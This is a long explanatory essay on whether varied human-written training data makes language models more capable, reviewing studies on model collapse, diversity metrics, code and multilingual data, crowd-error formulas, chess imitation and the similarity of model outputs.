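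Whether models retain rare content depends more on which human text stays in the training data than on how much. Suppose the original archive contains the only page about a local dialect. If each generation of models trains on a random tenth of the archive, it has a one-in-ten chance of training on that page, whereas training on the whole archive always includes it. In Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, keeping 10% of the original data prevented most of the rise in average perplexity, but that doesn't show that 10% is enough to preserve rare topics.

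Old archives are valuable because they contain little machine-written text. Roberts and colleagues used only pages collected before 2023 for that reason. Shumailov and colleagues argue that companies that collected the web early therefore have an advantage. Common Crawl's public archive reduces that advantage, though it can't replace private collections.

New facts have to come from outside the existing text, but people may not need to write them down many times. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) taught a model with 8 billion parameters the contents of a set of documents by generating new documents and questions from them. The model's scores kept improving up to 700 million synthetic tokens and ended up 4.4% better, in relative terms, than those of a system that looked up passages. A hospital could therefore write one careful description of a new procedure and have a model turn it into thousands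 of training examples.

Someone still has to write that first description, and in many fields nobody does. Von Werra points out that scientific papers record the end of the research process and rarely include the failed experiments or the discussions that led to the result. A model can rewrite a published paper in many styles, but it can't recover the failed attempts that the paper left out.

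## Does a wider range of training data make a model more capable?

Rewriting can't add subjects that the original text lacks, so developers have to decide how wide a range of human text to collect. Some of the benefit is obvious, since a model trained on Basque will understand Basque better than one that has never seen any. It is less obvious whether variety helps when the total amount of text stays the same, or improves a model at tasks unlike the added material. In small artificial experiments the effect can be dramatic. In the training of real models it is usually a few points on a test, and it is often hard to separate from the effect of having more text or cleaner text. (Whether it also matters who wrote the text is a separate question.)

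### Putting a number on variety

Ecologists describe a forest by its effective number of species. This is ten when ten species are equally common, and close to one when a single species makes up nearly every tree. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted the idea to text, images and other data. The user first chooses a similarity function, which rates each pair of texts from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For n texts, the ratings fill a table K with n rows and n columns, and the score is:

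VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K/n, which always add up to one. If the texts fall into separate groups of identical texts, each nonzero eigenvalue is one group's share of the texts. Four identical texts have a single nonzero eigenvalue of 1 and score 1. Two pairs have eigenvalues of ½ and ½ and score 2, and four unrelated texts score 4. Two texts that partly overlap, with a similarity of 0.5, have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25, so they count as about 1.75 texts.

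Rare material barely affects the Vendi Score. If 999 of 1,000 pages are copies of each other and the last is about something else, the score is 1.008. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) offers a family of scores that differ in how much weight they give to common items. For measuring diversity, it recommends versions of order 0.1 to 0.5, which give rare items more weight. At order 0.1, the same collection scores about 1.57.

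The score also depends on the similarity function. Researchers usually calculate similarity from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. If each list has 384 numbers, the score can't exceed 384, even for the entire web, so it is useful for comparing datasets but not for counting the subjects they cover.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 such measures, including the Vendi score. They distinguished three properties of a dataset: the number of categories, how evenly the texts are spread across them, and how different the categories are from each other. They then built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in only one of these properties, such as the number of topics, which ranged from 10 to 50, and checked whether each measure ranked the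 sets correctly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering, the Vendi score averaged 0.77 and the best measure 0.88. The most commonly used measure, the average distance between pairs of texts, did worse than several alternatives.

None of the 21 measures responded to only one of the three properties. A higher score could mean that a dataset covers more subjects, or only that it covers the same subjects more evenly. When the team switched to an embedding designed to capture writing style, the measures could no longer detect variety in topics.

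These scores also don't measure the quality of the text. Pages of random letters could score very well if each page differed from the others, so Friedman and Dieng advise pairing their score with a measure of quality. Finding out whether variety is useful for training requires experiments.

### Memorizing old tasks or solving new ones

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied how this ability depends on the variety of tasks in training. They used an artificial problem in which they could count the tasks exactly.

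Each task is a hidden rule that multiplies each of eight input numbers by its own fixed weight and adds up the results. The model reads a series of 16 inputs, each paired with a slightly noisy answer from the same rule, and predicts each answer from the examples before it. The team varied the number of rules in training but kept the total at 128 million series, so each rule appeared in 2 million series when there were 64 rules and in only about 3,900 when there were 32,768.

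One way for a model to do well is to memorize the training rules. For each prompt, it can then average them, giving each rule a weight proportional to:

exp(−2 × the sum of the rule's squared errors on the examples so far)

The model could learn to average the training rules, giving the most weight to those that best fit the examples in the prompt. No method does better when the prompt uses a training rule, but this one does badly when the prompt uses any other rule. The model could instead learn ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates any such rule from examples.

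With up to about 64 rules in training, the model's performance closely matched memorization, and it did poorly on new rules. With more rules, it moved towards the general method. Adding more series from the same rules made the model better at rules it had never seen only when training already included enough rules. The turning point was between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, and below it the extra series pushed the model towards memorization.

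The general method does slightly worse than memorization on the training rules, so the model got better at new tasks without reaching the lowest possible training loss. This is another reason not to judge a model by loss alone. Larger networks needed more rules before they switched to the general method, perhaps because they had more room to memorize the rules. Stronger weight decay, which also reduces the harm from repeating text, lowered the number of rules needed.

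Nobody can count the tasks in a collection of web pages, so we can't use these thresholds to estimate how much variety a language model needs. Ordinary web text may be well above any such threshold. Too little variety is probably a greater risk in post-training because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, instruction datasets are expensive to collect and tend to cover only a few fields.

Experiments with robots have had similar results. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin, Hu and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations of manipulation tasks and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. Success in unfamiliar places rose steadily with the number of environments and objects in the training data. Once there were enough demonstrations for each environment or object, further ones made little difference. In one afternoon, four people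 collected enough varied data for robots to succeed at two tasks about 90% of the time in new environments with new objects.

A hundred demonstrations in the same kitchen share the same counter, lighting and mugs, so a robot can learn to rely on details that won't be there in another kitchen. The study is good evidence that variety of surroundings can matter more than the number of demonstrations. But the robot was doing the task it had trained on, so the study doesn't show that practice at pouring water, for example, would help a robot fold towels.

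### One fact in many sentences

Wording the same facts in different ways can make training data more useful. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on biographies of invented people. When each biography appeared in only one wording, a model could learn to reproduce it and still be unable to answer a simple question, such as where the person was born. Further training on questions and answers about other people didn't fix this. When the biographies appeared in several wordings, with the sentences in different orders, the models could answer such questions.

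If a person's birthplace always follows the same string of words in the training data, the model can link the birthplace to that string. It may then fail to answer a question that contains the person's name but not the string. Varying the wording leaves the name as the only reliable clue, so the model links the birthplace to the name.

*Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) varied the number of contexts a fact appeared in separately from how often it was repeated. The artificial text had 100 facts, each a matched pair of tokens, like "France" and "Paris". Each sequence placed one fact among 48 filler tokens, following one of ten templates. Depending on the experiment, the templates differed in the pattern of the filler, the positions of the two fact tokens, or both. The team varied how many templates each fact appeared in, from one to nine, while keeping its total number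 of appearances about the same. They then gave the model the first half of a sequence, which contained the first token of a pair, and checked whether it supplied the other in the second half.

Every model eventually reached perfect accuracy on the combinations of fact and template in its training data, though more variety made learning slower. The models differed when tested on familiar facts in templates where they had never seen them. If the position of the fact tokens varied between templates, models that had seen each fact in only one or two templates made severe errors, and further training didn't help. If the tokens were always in the same two positions, low variety only slightly delayed learning, because the model could find them by position.

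The best amount of variety also depended on how long the models were trained. After about 3,000 steps, models with an intermediate number of templates per fact were the most accurate on unfamiliar templates. By 16,000 steps, models with the most templates per fact had caught up. A developer who compares datasets in short trial runs could therefore reject a more varied dataset that would have done as well or better in a full run.

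The models trained on little variety were large enough to represent the general solution, but training on narrow data didn't lead to it. The team copied the input and output layers from a well-trained model, froze them, and trained the rest of the network on facts that each appeared in a single template. With those layers in place, the model could recall facts in unfamiliar templates much better. When the team instead continued to train a good model on the narrow data, its performance in unfamiliar templates fell.

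These networks had only four layers and the filler came from a vocabulary of three tokens, so real language models may be more robust. Still, the result helps explain the benefits of rephrasing web pages in varied styles. It also means that some gains from "diverse" data don't require new facts or subjects.

### Does code help with ordinary language?

Code is the best-known example of one kind of text that seems to improve a model's performance on another. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024) trained models of 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters on data with and without code in *To Code, or Not To Code?* Compared with training on text alone, adding code raised scores by up to 8.2% on reasoning in ordinary language and up to 4.2% on general knowledge. These gains are relative, so 8.2% on a score of 50 would be about four points.

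In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens each. They trained some models only on web pages and others on a mix of 70% web pages and 30% code. The scores below are averages over seven tests of common sense and school science, none of which involves programming.

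| Method of choosing web pages | Web pages only | 70% web pages, 30% code |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 47.66 | 49.28 |
| Variety, top 50% | 48.17 | 49.17 |
| Variety, top 40% | 48.91 | 49.90 |
| Quality, top 40% | 50.21 | 51.53 |

Replacing almost a third of the web text with code raised the average score by 1.0 to 1.6 points in all four cases. This is the kind of evidence needed to support the strong version of the coverage claim, because the total amount of text stayed the same and the tests were unlike the added code.

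The reason is less clear. Code might teach a model to follow steps in order and keep track of what each name refers to. Or code may simply be better text than the average web page, because code files also contain explanations in English and programmers have to write carefully enough for the program to run. Text quality can't easily explain the whole gain, since code also helped when it replaced part of a web collection that had passed a quality filter. The gain is small, though, and two-thirds of the text was still ordinary web pages, so these results aren't evidence that a model trained mostly on code would be better at common sense.

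### Languages share knowledge and compete for space

Adding a language can help a model with the languages it already knows, because many facts and patterns of reasoning are the same across languages. It can also hurt, because the same parameters have to store more vocabulary and grammar. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. In *ATLAS* (2025), Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues measured both effects in 774 training runs, covering more than 400 languages and models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters.

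They estimate that supporting twice as many languages without losing performance requires a model 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as much text in total. Because that text is divided among twice as many languages, the larger model needs 17% less text for each one.

Training computation is proportional to model size times the amount of text, so it rises by a factor of 1.18 × 1.66, or 1.96. Training a separate model for the new languages would double it. Combining the languages therefore saves hardly any computation, but it saves text, which is the scarcer resource for most languages. The 17% is an average, and transfer tends to be stronger between languages that are related or share a script, such as Swedish and Norwegian.

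A limit on storage would explain why the larger model is needed. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they think is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. A model with 50 million parameters could hold only 100 million bits, so a new language or dialect would soon displace other knowledge.

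Experiments with Basque fit this explanation. For *BERnaT* (2025), Azurmendi, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues trained encoders, which convert text into numbers for tasks such as classification and don't write text. Their standard collection had 1.22 billion words, mostly from news sites, Wikipedia and filtered web pages. A second collection had 188 million words from social media and 21 million from books written between the 16th century and 1975, before or during the spread of standard Basque. A classifier labelled 73% of the sentences in the old books non-standard, compared with 0.1% in Wikipedia. The team tested the models on nine tasks in standard Basque and six that used dialect, social media or historical text.

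| Parameters | Standard text only | Non-standard text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 million | 72.6 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
| 124 million | 73.7 | 72.0 | 73.8 |
| 355 million | 75.4 | 73.4 | 76.2 |

The smallest model gained nothing on average from the mixture, while the largest gained almost a point. Azurmendi and colleagues conclude that varied language benefits larger models more and doesn't harm performance on standard tasks.

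The individual scores support only part of that conclusion. The largest model's average on the standard tasks rose from 76.8 to 77.9 when it was trained on both collections. But the gain came from one task, working out which words refer to the same person or thing, where the score rose from 58.0 to 69.7. The smallest model trained on standard text scored 64.5 on that task, so the large model's 58.0 looks like an unlucky result. Without this task, the large model trained on both collections does slightly worse on standard Basque, averaging 78.9 compared with 79.2.

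The gains on non-standard Basque are more consistent, though small. The large model trained on both collections did better than the one trained on standard text alone on five of the six tasks, and slightly worse on the sixth, a test of logical inference in three dialects. Overall, the results look more like improvement on the kinds of text the model has seen than a general increase in ability.

The mixture also contained 17% more words than the standard collection, which makes it harder to separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. A fairer test would have removed 209 million words of standard text to make room for the varied text. Training on the varied text also often became unstable with the usual settings, so the team had to adjust the parameters in smaller steps.

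### Can variety replace quantity?

*A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (Estève, Servan and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison in French by matching the sizes of the datasets. The team started with a random 5% of a 2.4-billion-word collection of Wikipedia and other public text. To build one dataset, they added sentences from the remainder that made the distribution of words more varied, usually because the sentences contained rare words. To build another, they added sentences at random until it was roughly the same size. They then trained a 200-million-parameter encoder on each dataset, using the same amount of computation.

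The paper's main result is that developers can cut the training data by up to 94% and the training time by up to 73% with no loss of performance. This is little evidence about the value of variety, because random selection did just as well. On a difficult test of language understanding called MEDIA, for example, the encoders trained on about 150 million words scored 82.4 with either selection method, and the encoder trained on all 2.4 billion words scored 82.6.

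This result probably has more to do with the tests than with the earlier training data. Before each test, the team trained the whole network further on up to 393,000 examples of the task. Even the encoder trained on only the random base of 105 million words scored within 1.5 points of the one trained on the full dataset on five of the six tests. After so much training on the task, an encoder's earlier training data may hardly matter.

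The team froze the encoders and trained only a small extra layer for each task, to see what the encoders had already learned. In this setup, variety in the training data made a clear difference on two of the tests. The table gives the scores on MEDIA.

| Words in the dataset | Random sentences | Sentences chosen for variety |
|---|---|---|
| About 150 million | 51.9 | 61.5 |
| 230 to 240 million | 59.7 | 61.7 |
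| About 400 million | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| 2.4 billion (full dataset) | 58.9 | |

With about 150 million words of training data, greater variety raised the score on one test by almost ten points and on the other from 80.2 to 84.3. By 400 million words the advantage had disappeared, probably because a random sample of that size already contains most of the useful rare words. Variety therefore partly substituted for quantity. On MEDIA, 147 million words chosen for variety did at least as well as 401 million chosen at random.

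The experiment found this saving with only one kind of variety, one small model and two of the six tests. Training on the full dataset also gave slightly lower scores than training on 400 million random words, so more text didn't reliably raise scores. The experiment gives no reason to think that a developer with trillions of tokens could discard most of them, but it does suggest that variety is most useful to developers who have little text.

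### Filters that narrow the data

Developers of large models usually select for quality, which can make the data narrower. One popular filter, DCLM-fastText, is a small classifier trained to recognize text that resembles instructions or questions and answers. Ma and colleagues compared it with a method that selects for variety. They gave each page a leverage score, which depends on how well the pages already selected cover its content:

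score = Σ zᵢ²/(sᵢ + λ)

The sum runs over the main directions of meaning in the embeddings. For each direction, zᵢ is how strongly the new page points that way, sᵢ is the share of the selected pages' content that already does, and λ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A page that points entirely in one direction scores about 10 if that direction's share is 10%, and nearly 1,000 if the share is 0.1%. The method repeatedly adds the pages with the highest scores and updates the shares.

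Selecting web pages for variety raised their Vendi score from 168, with random selection, to 204. When the team kept the top 40% of pages, the average on the seven tests of common sense and school science rose from 47.66 to 48.91. Keeping the same proportion with the quality filter raised the average to 50.21, about twice the improvement.

On programming, selecting pages for variety worked better than the quality filter. The team measured how well each model predicted correct programs, in bits per byte, where lower is better. Models trained on web pages alone scored 2.56 with pages chosen for variety, 2.67 with the quality filter, and 2.73 with random pages. The filter had apparently discarded many pages that contained code. It still did better than random selection, although it wasn't designed to help with programming, so its benefits go beyond question answering.

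A developer can also fix this gap directly by adding code. When the team made code 30% of the training data, the score improved from 2.67 to 0.64 for the quality-filtered mix and from 2.56 to 0.62 for the pages chosen for variety. Adding code mattered far more than how the team had selected the web pages. The best overall compromise combined quality-filtered web pages with code chosen for variety, which did better on both text and code than combining web pages chosen for variety with code chosen at random.

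That fix works for code because every developer knows that programming matters and has tests for it. But if a filter removes most pages about repairing fishing nets, probably nobody will notice. In Basque, a filter that favors standard, well-edited text would remove much of the social media and historical writing that helped with non-standard tasks.

### Do benchmarks reward narrow data?

The seven tests that Ma and colleagues used consist of multiple-choice questions in English, and the quality filter selects text that resembles questions and answers, so some of its advantage may come from practice with the format. But narrowness alone doesn't raise scores. Ma and colleagues also tested a method that selects pages resembling Wikipedia and books. It scored 44.84 when it kept 40% of the pages, almost three points below random selection. The quality filter's examples covered a broad range of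 topics, so the text it selects may be fairly varied in subject despite its narrow form, which could be why the filter works so well.

An average score can also miss the loss of rare subjects. Suppose one test question in a thousand is about a particular regional law. If a model loses all its knowledge of that law, its score drops by at most 0.1 points, far less than the gaps between methods of selecting pages. A filter that makes the model slightly better at common questions would raise the average score even if it removed hundreds of rare subjects that the test doesn't cover.

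Research on images shows that the measured benefit of more data can depend on the test. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google compared datasets of up to 100 billion images with accompanying text in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025). On common tests of classifying images and matching them to captions, which mostly reflect Western content, the largest dataset brought little further improvement. It brought larger gains on tests of cultural diversity and also improved performance in languages with little text. The team found that a standard quality filter, which usually raises scores, could reduce the range of cultures in the data.

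Judged only by the common tests, the extra images would have seemed nearly useless. The study can't fully separate variety from quantity, because a larger random sample of the web contains more of everything. But the smaller datasets already had plenty of examples of common concepts, so the additional rare concepts are the most likely source of the gains. The gains were also mostly on the kinds of content that the extra images supplied, which supports the weaker version of the coverage claim, that a model needs examples of whatever people expect it to handle.

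There is less evidence for a broader effect. Training on code improves performance on ordinary language, training on one language helps with related languages, and varied wording makes facts easier for a model to recall. Tests of widely known subjects would miss much of any benefit in other subjects.

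## Do many human perspectives add ability, or only more text?

Two people can write about the same subject in the same language and still make different mistakes. If those mistakes cancel out, a model trained on both people's work could be more accurate than one trained on twice as much from either, even if neither knows a fact that the other lacks. For people guessing a number, the benefit follows an exact formula:

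(crowd's error)² = average of the individual squared errors − spread of the guesses

The crowd's guess is the average of all the guesses, and the spread is their average squared distance from it. Suppose a jar holds 100 sweets and three people guess 80, 110 and 125. The crowd's guess is 105, so its squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. The squared distances from 105 are 625, 25 and 400, so the spread is 350. Subtracting the spread from the average individual error gives the crowd's squared error: 375 − 350 = 25.

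The formula always holds, so the crowd's squared error is never larger than its members' average. But more varied guesses don't always help, because a wild guess can raise the average individual error more than it raises the spread. If a fourth person guesses 200, the spread rises from 350 to about 1,955, but the average individual error rises from 375 to about 2,781, so the crowd's squared error rises from 25 to about 827. IBM's claim that diverse human experience makes all predictive models more accurate is therefore too sweeping.

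Averaging also can't remove a mistake that everyone makes. If the jar has a false bottom that makes all three people guess 20 higher, their guesses become 100, 130 and 145. The spread is still 350, but the crowd's squared error is now 625.

For a larger crowd, let σ² be the typical squared error of one person and ρ the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The expected squared error of the average of n people is:

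σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, a million people together are only as accurate as five people whose errors are unrelated. If the correlation is 0.05, ten people are as accurate as about seven. Adding people who make different mistakes can therefore help much more than adding people of the same kind, which soon stops helping.

### Teams that search for a solution

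Averaging works for estimates, but not for problems like designing a bridge. Page argues in *Making the Difference* that varied teams do well on such problems because their members' problem-solving tools work better in combination. When one person gets stuck, another can continue from that point.

Hong and Page (2004) used a simulation to test whether diverse perspectives add ability, and described it in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each artificial problem solver had three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It moved whenever one of its steps led to a point with a higher value and stopped when none did. In a team, each solver started where the previous one had stopped, so the team got stuck only at points where no member could find a higher value.

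| Longest step and team size | Score of the best solvers as a team | Score of random solvers as a team |
|---|---|---|
| 12 steps, ten solvers | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 12 steps, twenty solvers | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 20 steps, ten solvers | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The best solvers tended to have similar step lengths and so got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page summed up the result as "diversity trumps ability".

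The solvers on the random teams were almost as able as the best ones, though. In one run, the best solver averaged 87.3 working alone and the worst 84.3. Every solver could tell which of two points was better, so a weak member could never make the team's answer worse, unlike the person who guessed 200 sweets. The simulation is therefore more like writing a program that has to pass a set of tests than like forecasting sales, where nobody can check the answer in advance.

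Hong and Page also offered a theorem. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson calls it wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. The theorem assumes that no single type of solver always finds the best solution, but that all the types together always do. It compares a random team large enough to include every type with a team of copies of the best type. With six types, for example, it could compare fifty solvers drawn at random with the best fifty of 10,000 draws, who would almost certainly be identical. Thompson points out that the theorem would apply to hiring only if an employer could make copies of the job applicants.

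This objection to the theorem seems right, but Thompson's objection to the simulation is less convincing. She reproduced the original result but found that teams chosen for maximum diversity did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She therefore credits randomness, a well-known way to improve search algorithms, rather than diversity. But the test used Hong and Page's own measure of diversity, which compares step lengths position by position. By this measure, a solver with steps of 5, 6 and 9 is completely different from one with steps of 9, 5 and 6. With steps of up to 20, a team of ten could get the maximum score with only ten different lengths, whereas a random team uses about 16 on average. The teams chosen for maximum diversity could therefore have done worse because the measure is poor, rather than because variety doesn't help.

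*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* describes a replication and analysis of Hong and Page's models. It concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but these models provide no reliable evidence of when it does.

Even if the simulation's result is sound, it concerns differences in how people approach problems. Hong and Page distinguish these from differences in ethnicity, gender or culture, which matter in their framework only if they lead people to think differently. They also warn that people from different backgrounds often have more conflict and less trust when they work together. That problem doesn't apply to training data, because the people who write it don't have to work together.

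### A chess model that outplays its teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used chess to test whether a language model can do better than the people it learns to imitate. They trained networks with 50 million parameters to continue written records of games from Lichess, a public chess site. They trained one network only on games between players rated up to 1000, another on games between players rated up to 1300, and a third on games between players rated up to 1500. They gave the networks neither the rules nor a view of the board.

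The result depended on temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses among possible continuations. If the model gives a move the probability p, then at temperature T it plays that move with a probability proportional to:

p^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, the model reproduces the players' mix of good and bad moves, but near zero it almost always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability.

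Suppose three players each find the best move 60% of the time, and each makes a different blunder the other 40%. A model trained on all three gives the best move a probability of 60% and each blunder about 13%. At a temperature of 1, the model is no better than the players. At 0.5 it plays the best move 87% of the time, and near zero it does so every time, as if the players had voted. But if 60% of the players' moves were the same blunder, a temperature near zero would make the model blunder every time.

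At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95% of the points in their games. For the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per move. Much of that improvement came from a small number of positions, as one would expect if the model was avoiding occasional blunders.

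The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues think this is because the players' mistakes were too similar. In positions that came up often, the choice of moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose. But the two successful networks both stopped at about 1500, which may be as well as a network of this size can play without seeing the board. A better test would keep the rating limit fixed and change only how much the players' mistakes differ. The team directly varied how much its sources differed only in an artificial sorting problem. There, a model beat its best teacher when the teachers varied widely and the temperature was low.

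The team also proves that this benefit can come from one teacher if that person's mistakes are random, because they cancel out over many games. The model is only removing mistakes from moves that people already play. Zhang and colleagues stress that their results give no evidence of solutions that a human expert couldn't have devised.

### Putting together what different people know

Some members of the same team looked for other ways a model could outperform the sources of its training data. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), they invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, created artificial experts that were each given some of the facts, and trained small models on text the experts generated.

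| How the model beats its sources | What the training text must contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Canceling out mistakes | Many accounts of the same facts, with unrelated mistakes | Over 80% accuracy from 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts |
| Finding the right expert | Experts who write more about what they know | Almost perfect accuracy from experts who each knew 1% or 10% of the facts |
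| Combining facts | Many examples of facts being combined | 34% accuracy on questions that no expert could answer, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut |

Experts' mistakes can cancel out when they are scattered over many different wrong answers. If 100 experts are each right 20% of the time, about 20 of them give the right answer, which makes it the most common one if the other 80 answers are widely scattered. If those 80 were divided evenly among three popular misconceptions, each would get about 27 votes and the model would learn a misconception instead.

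Common misconceptions need not be fatal if people mostly write about subjects they know. In the experiment, an expert who was right about a subject a fraction s of the time wrote down each fact with probability:

αs + (1 − α)

With α at 1, experts never wrote about subjects they knew nothing about. With α at 0.8, they wrote down facts on such subjects a fifth as often as someone with perfect knowledge would. The model became more accurate as α rose. Real experts tend to write more about their own fields, but many people write confidently about medicine without knowing much about it, so it is hard to say how closely people writing on the web keep to subjects they know.

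Combining facts was much harder. One expert might know which company Anna works for and another might know which city that company is in, but neither knows which city Anna works in. The model had learned nearly all the individual facts, yet it answered only 34% of such questions correctly. That was after training on 80,000 examples of combined facts that a single expert could have supplied. Adding varied wordings of the individual facts raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step, here the company's name, raised it to over 60%.

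Only the canceling of mistakes depends on having several people cover the same subject. In the other two cases, the gain comes from each expert supplying facts that the others lack, and a single author who knew all of those facts could have supplied them too. These results therefore support collecting text from specialists in many fields, but provide little evidence about whether a model needs several specialists who see the same field differently.

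### Several voices inside one model

Recent models, especially those called reasoning models, often write out long working before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that this helps partly because the model simulates a discussion between people with different personalities and expertise. They gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to count features of conversation in the working, such as questions followed by answers, changes of approach and disagreements.

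Allowing for differences in length, DeepSeek-R1's working was 34.5 percentage points more likely to include questions and answers than that of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, and 21.3 points more likely to include a change of approach. Gemini also estimated how many distinct voices each piece of working contained. The team checked this method on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, and the estimates matched the real number of speakers fairly well. But a debate has several speakers, and a person working alone also says things like "wait, that can't be right", so the check can't confirm that such a remark in a model's working comes from a separate voice.

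The better evidence comes from experiments that changed the model's behavior. The team used a smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and found a pattern in its internal activity that tends to appear with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Then they strengthened this pattern while the model played Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. To make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can calculate (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

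Strengthening the surprise pattern raised accuracy on 1,024 Countdown problems from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. This is good evidence that the pattern affects performance at Countdown, but much weaker evidence that a variety of viewpoints does. The same change made the model check its answers far more often, and in this game that alone could explain much of the gain. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern helped only about 4 points more than strengthening a random pattern unrelated to conversation, so most of the improvement was specific to the surprise pattern.

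The team also trained models with 3 billion parameters on worked solutions to the same problems, written as either dialogues or monologues. It then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for correct answers at Countdown. After 40 steps, a Qwen model that started from dialogues got about 38% right, compared with 28% for one that started from monologues. With a Llama model, the scores after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. This supports the idea that a conversational format helps small models learn. However, a Qwen model trained on neither format eventually caught up with the one that started from dialogues, after developing some of the same conversational habits without being rewarded for them.

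None of these experiments varied how many people had contributed to the training data. A single larger Qwen model wrote every voice in the dialogues. Models presumably learned to argue with themselves from human writing, but they may need only enough examples of argument to learn how, not a continuing supply of text from people with new opinions.

### How alike are the models' answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found remarkably little variety in models' answers to open-ended questions, which might be surprising if models do learn from a huge variety of people. They asked 25 models 100 questions, 50 times each, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of model-question pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.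 Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these numbers exaggerate the problem. Jiang's team had compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated questions, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. But any two metaphors about time will share a subject, a format and many words. Schaeffer's team found that when two answers to the same question expressed different ideas, their similarity was still typically about 0.7, and it exceeded 0.8 in 20% to 32% of such pairs. In Jiang's data, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, so the effect is real but smaller than it first appeared. Jiang's team now describes its original comparison as only a reference for the scale.

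The models did strongly favor one metaphor. When Schaeffer's team asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, as did 90.2% in the original team's data from 43 other models. People have made this comparison since antiquity, so the models may only be reflecting human habits. Neither team could compare the models' answers with people's. Schaeffer's team collected a few answers from paid volunteers online, but suspected that most of these had come from language models too.

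Across twelve topics, some prompts asking for more original answers cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be sorted by idea, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. The models could give more varied answers than they usually did, though perhaps not by much.

These findings matter for ability if the models' mistakes are as similar as their metaphors. The formula for correlated errors implies that asking ten models the same question would then be little better than asking one. But both studies used questions with no right answer, so they didn't test whether models make the same mistakes. If ten models all gave the correct answer to a geometry problem, more variety would not be an improvement.

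### Whose judgment shapes the answers?

In post-training, often only a few people judge each answer. Jiang's team collected 25 judgments for every item and found that people frequently disagreed about which of two answers was better. Reward models and other automatic judges matched the average human rating less well when people disagreed or when the answers were about equally good. Part of this drop is to be expected, because answers of similar quality leave little difference for a score to track.

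Adding judges shows more reliably what most people prefer. If 60% of a population prefers answer A, a majority of three random judges will choose it 65% of the time, and a majority of 25 will choose it 85% of the time. The extra judges improve accuracy when the question is factual and each judge has a 60% chance of being right. But when people are choosing between two poems, more judges only make it more certain that the model will suit the 60% and disappoint the other 40%.

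Recruiting judges from more countries changes which preferences the model learns. In the PRISM project, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. Data like this can show whether a model pleases people in Brazil as much as people in Britain, which matters to its users. But learning to be more formal with some users and more direct with others doesn't make a model better at chemistry. Judges from new places would add ability if they corrected errors that the other judges shared, for example about local law. Testing that would require questions with known answers.

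### Does AI need people to keep thinking differently?

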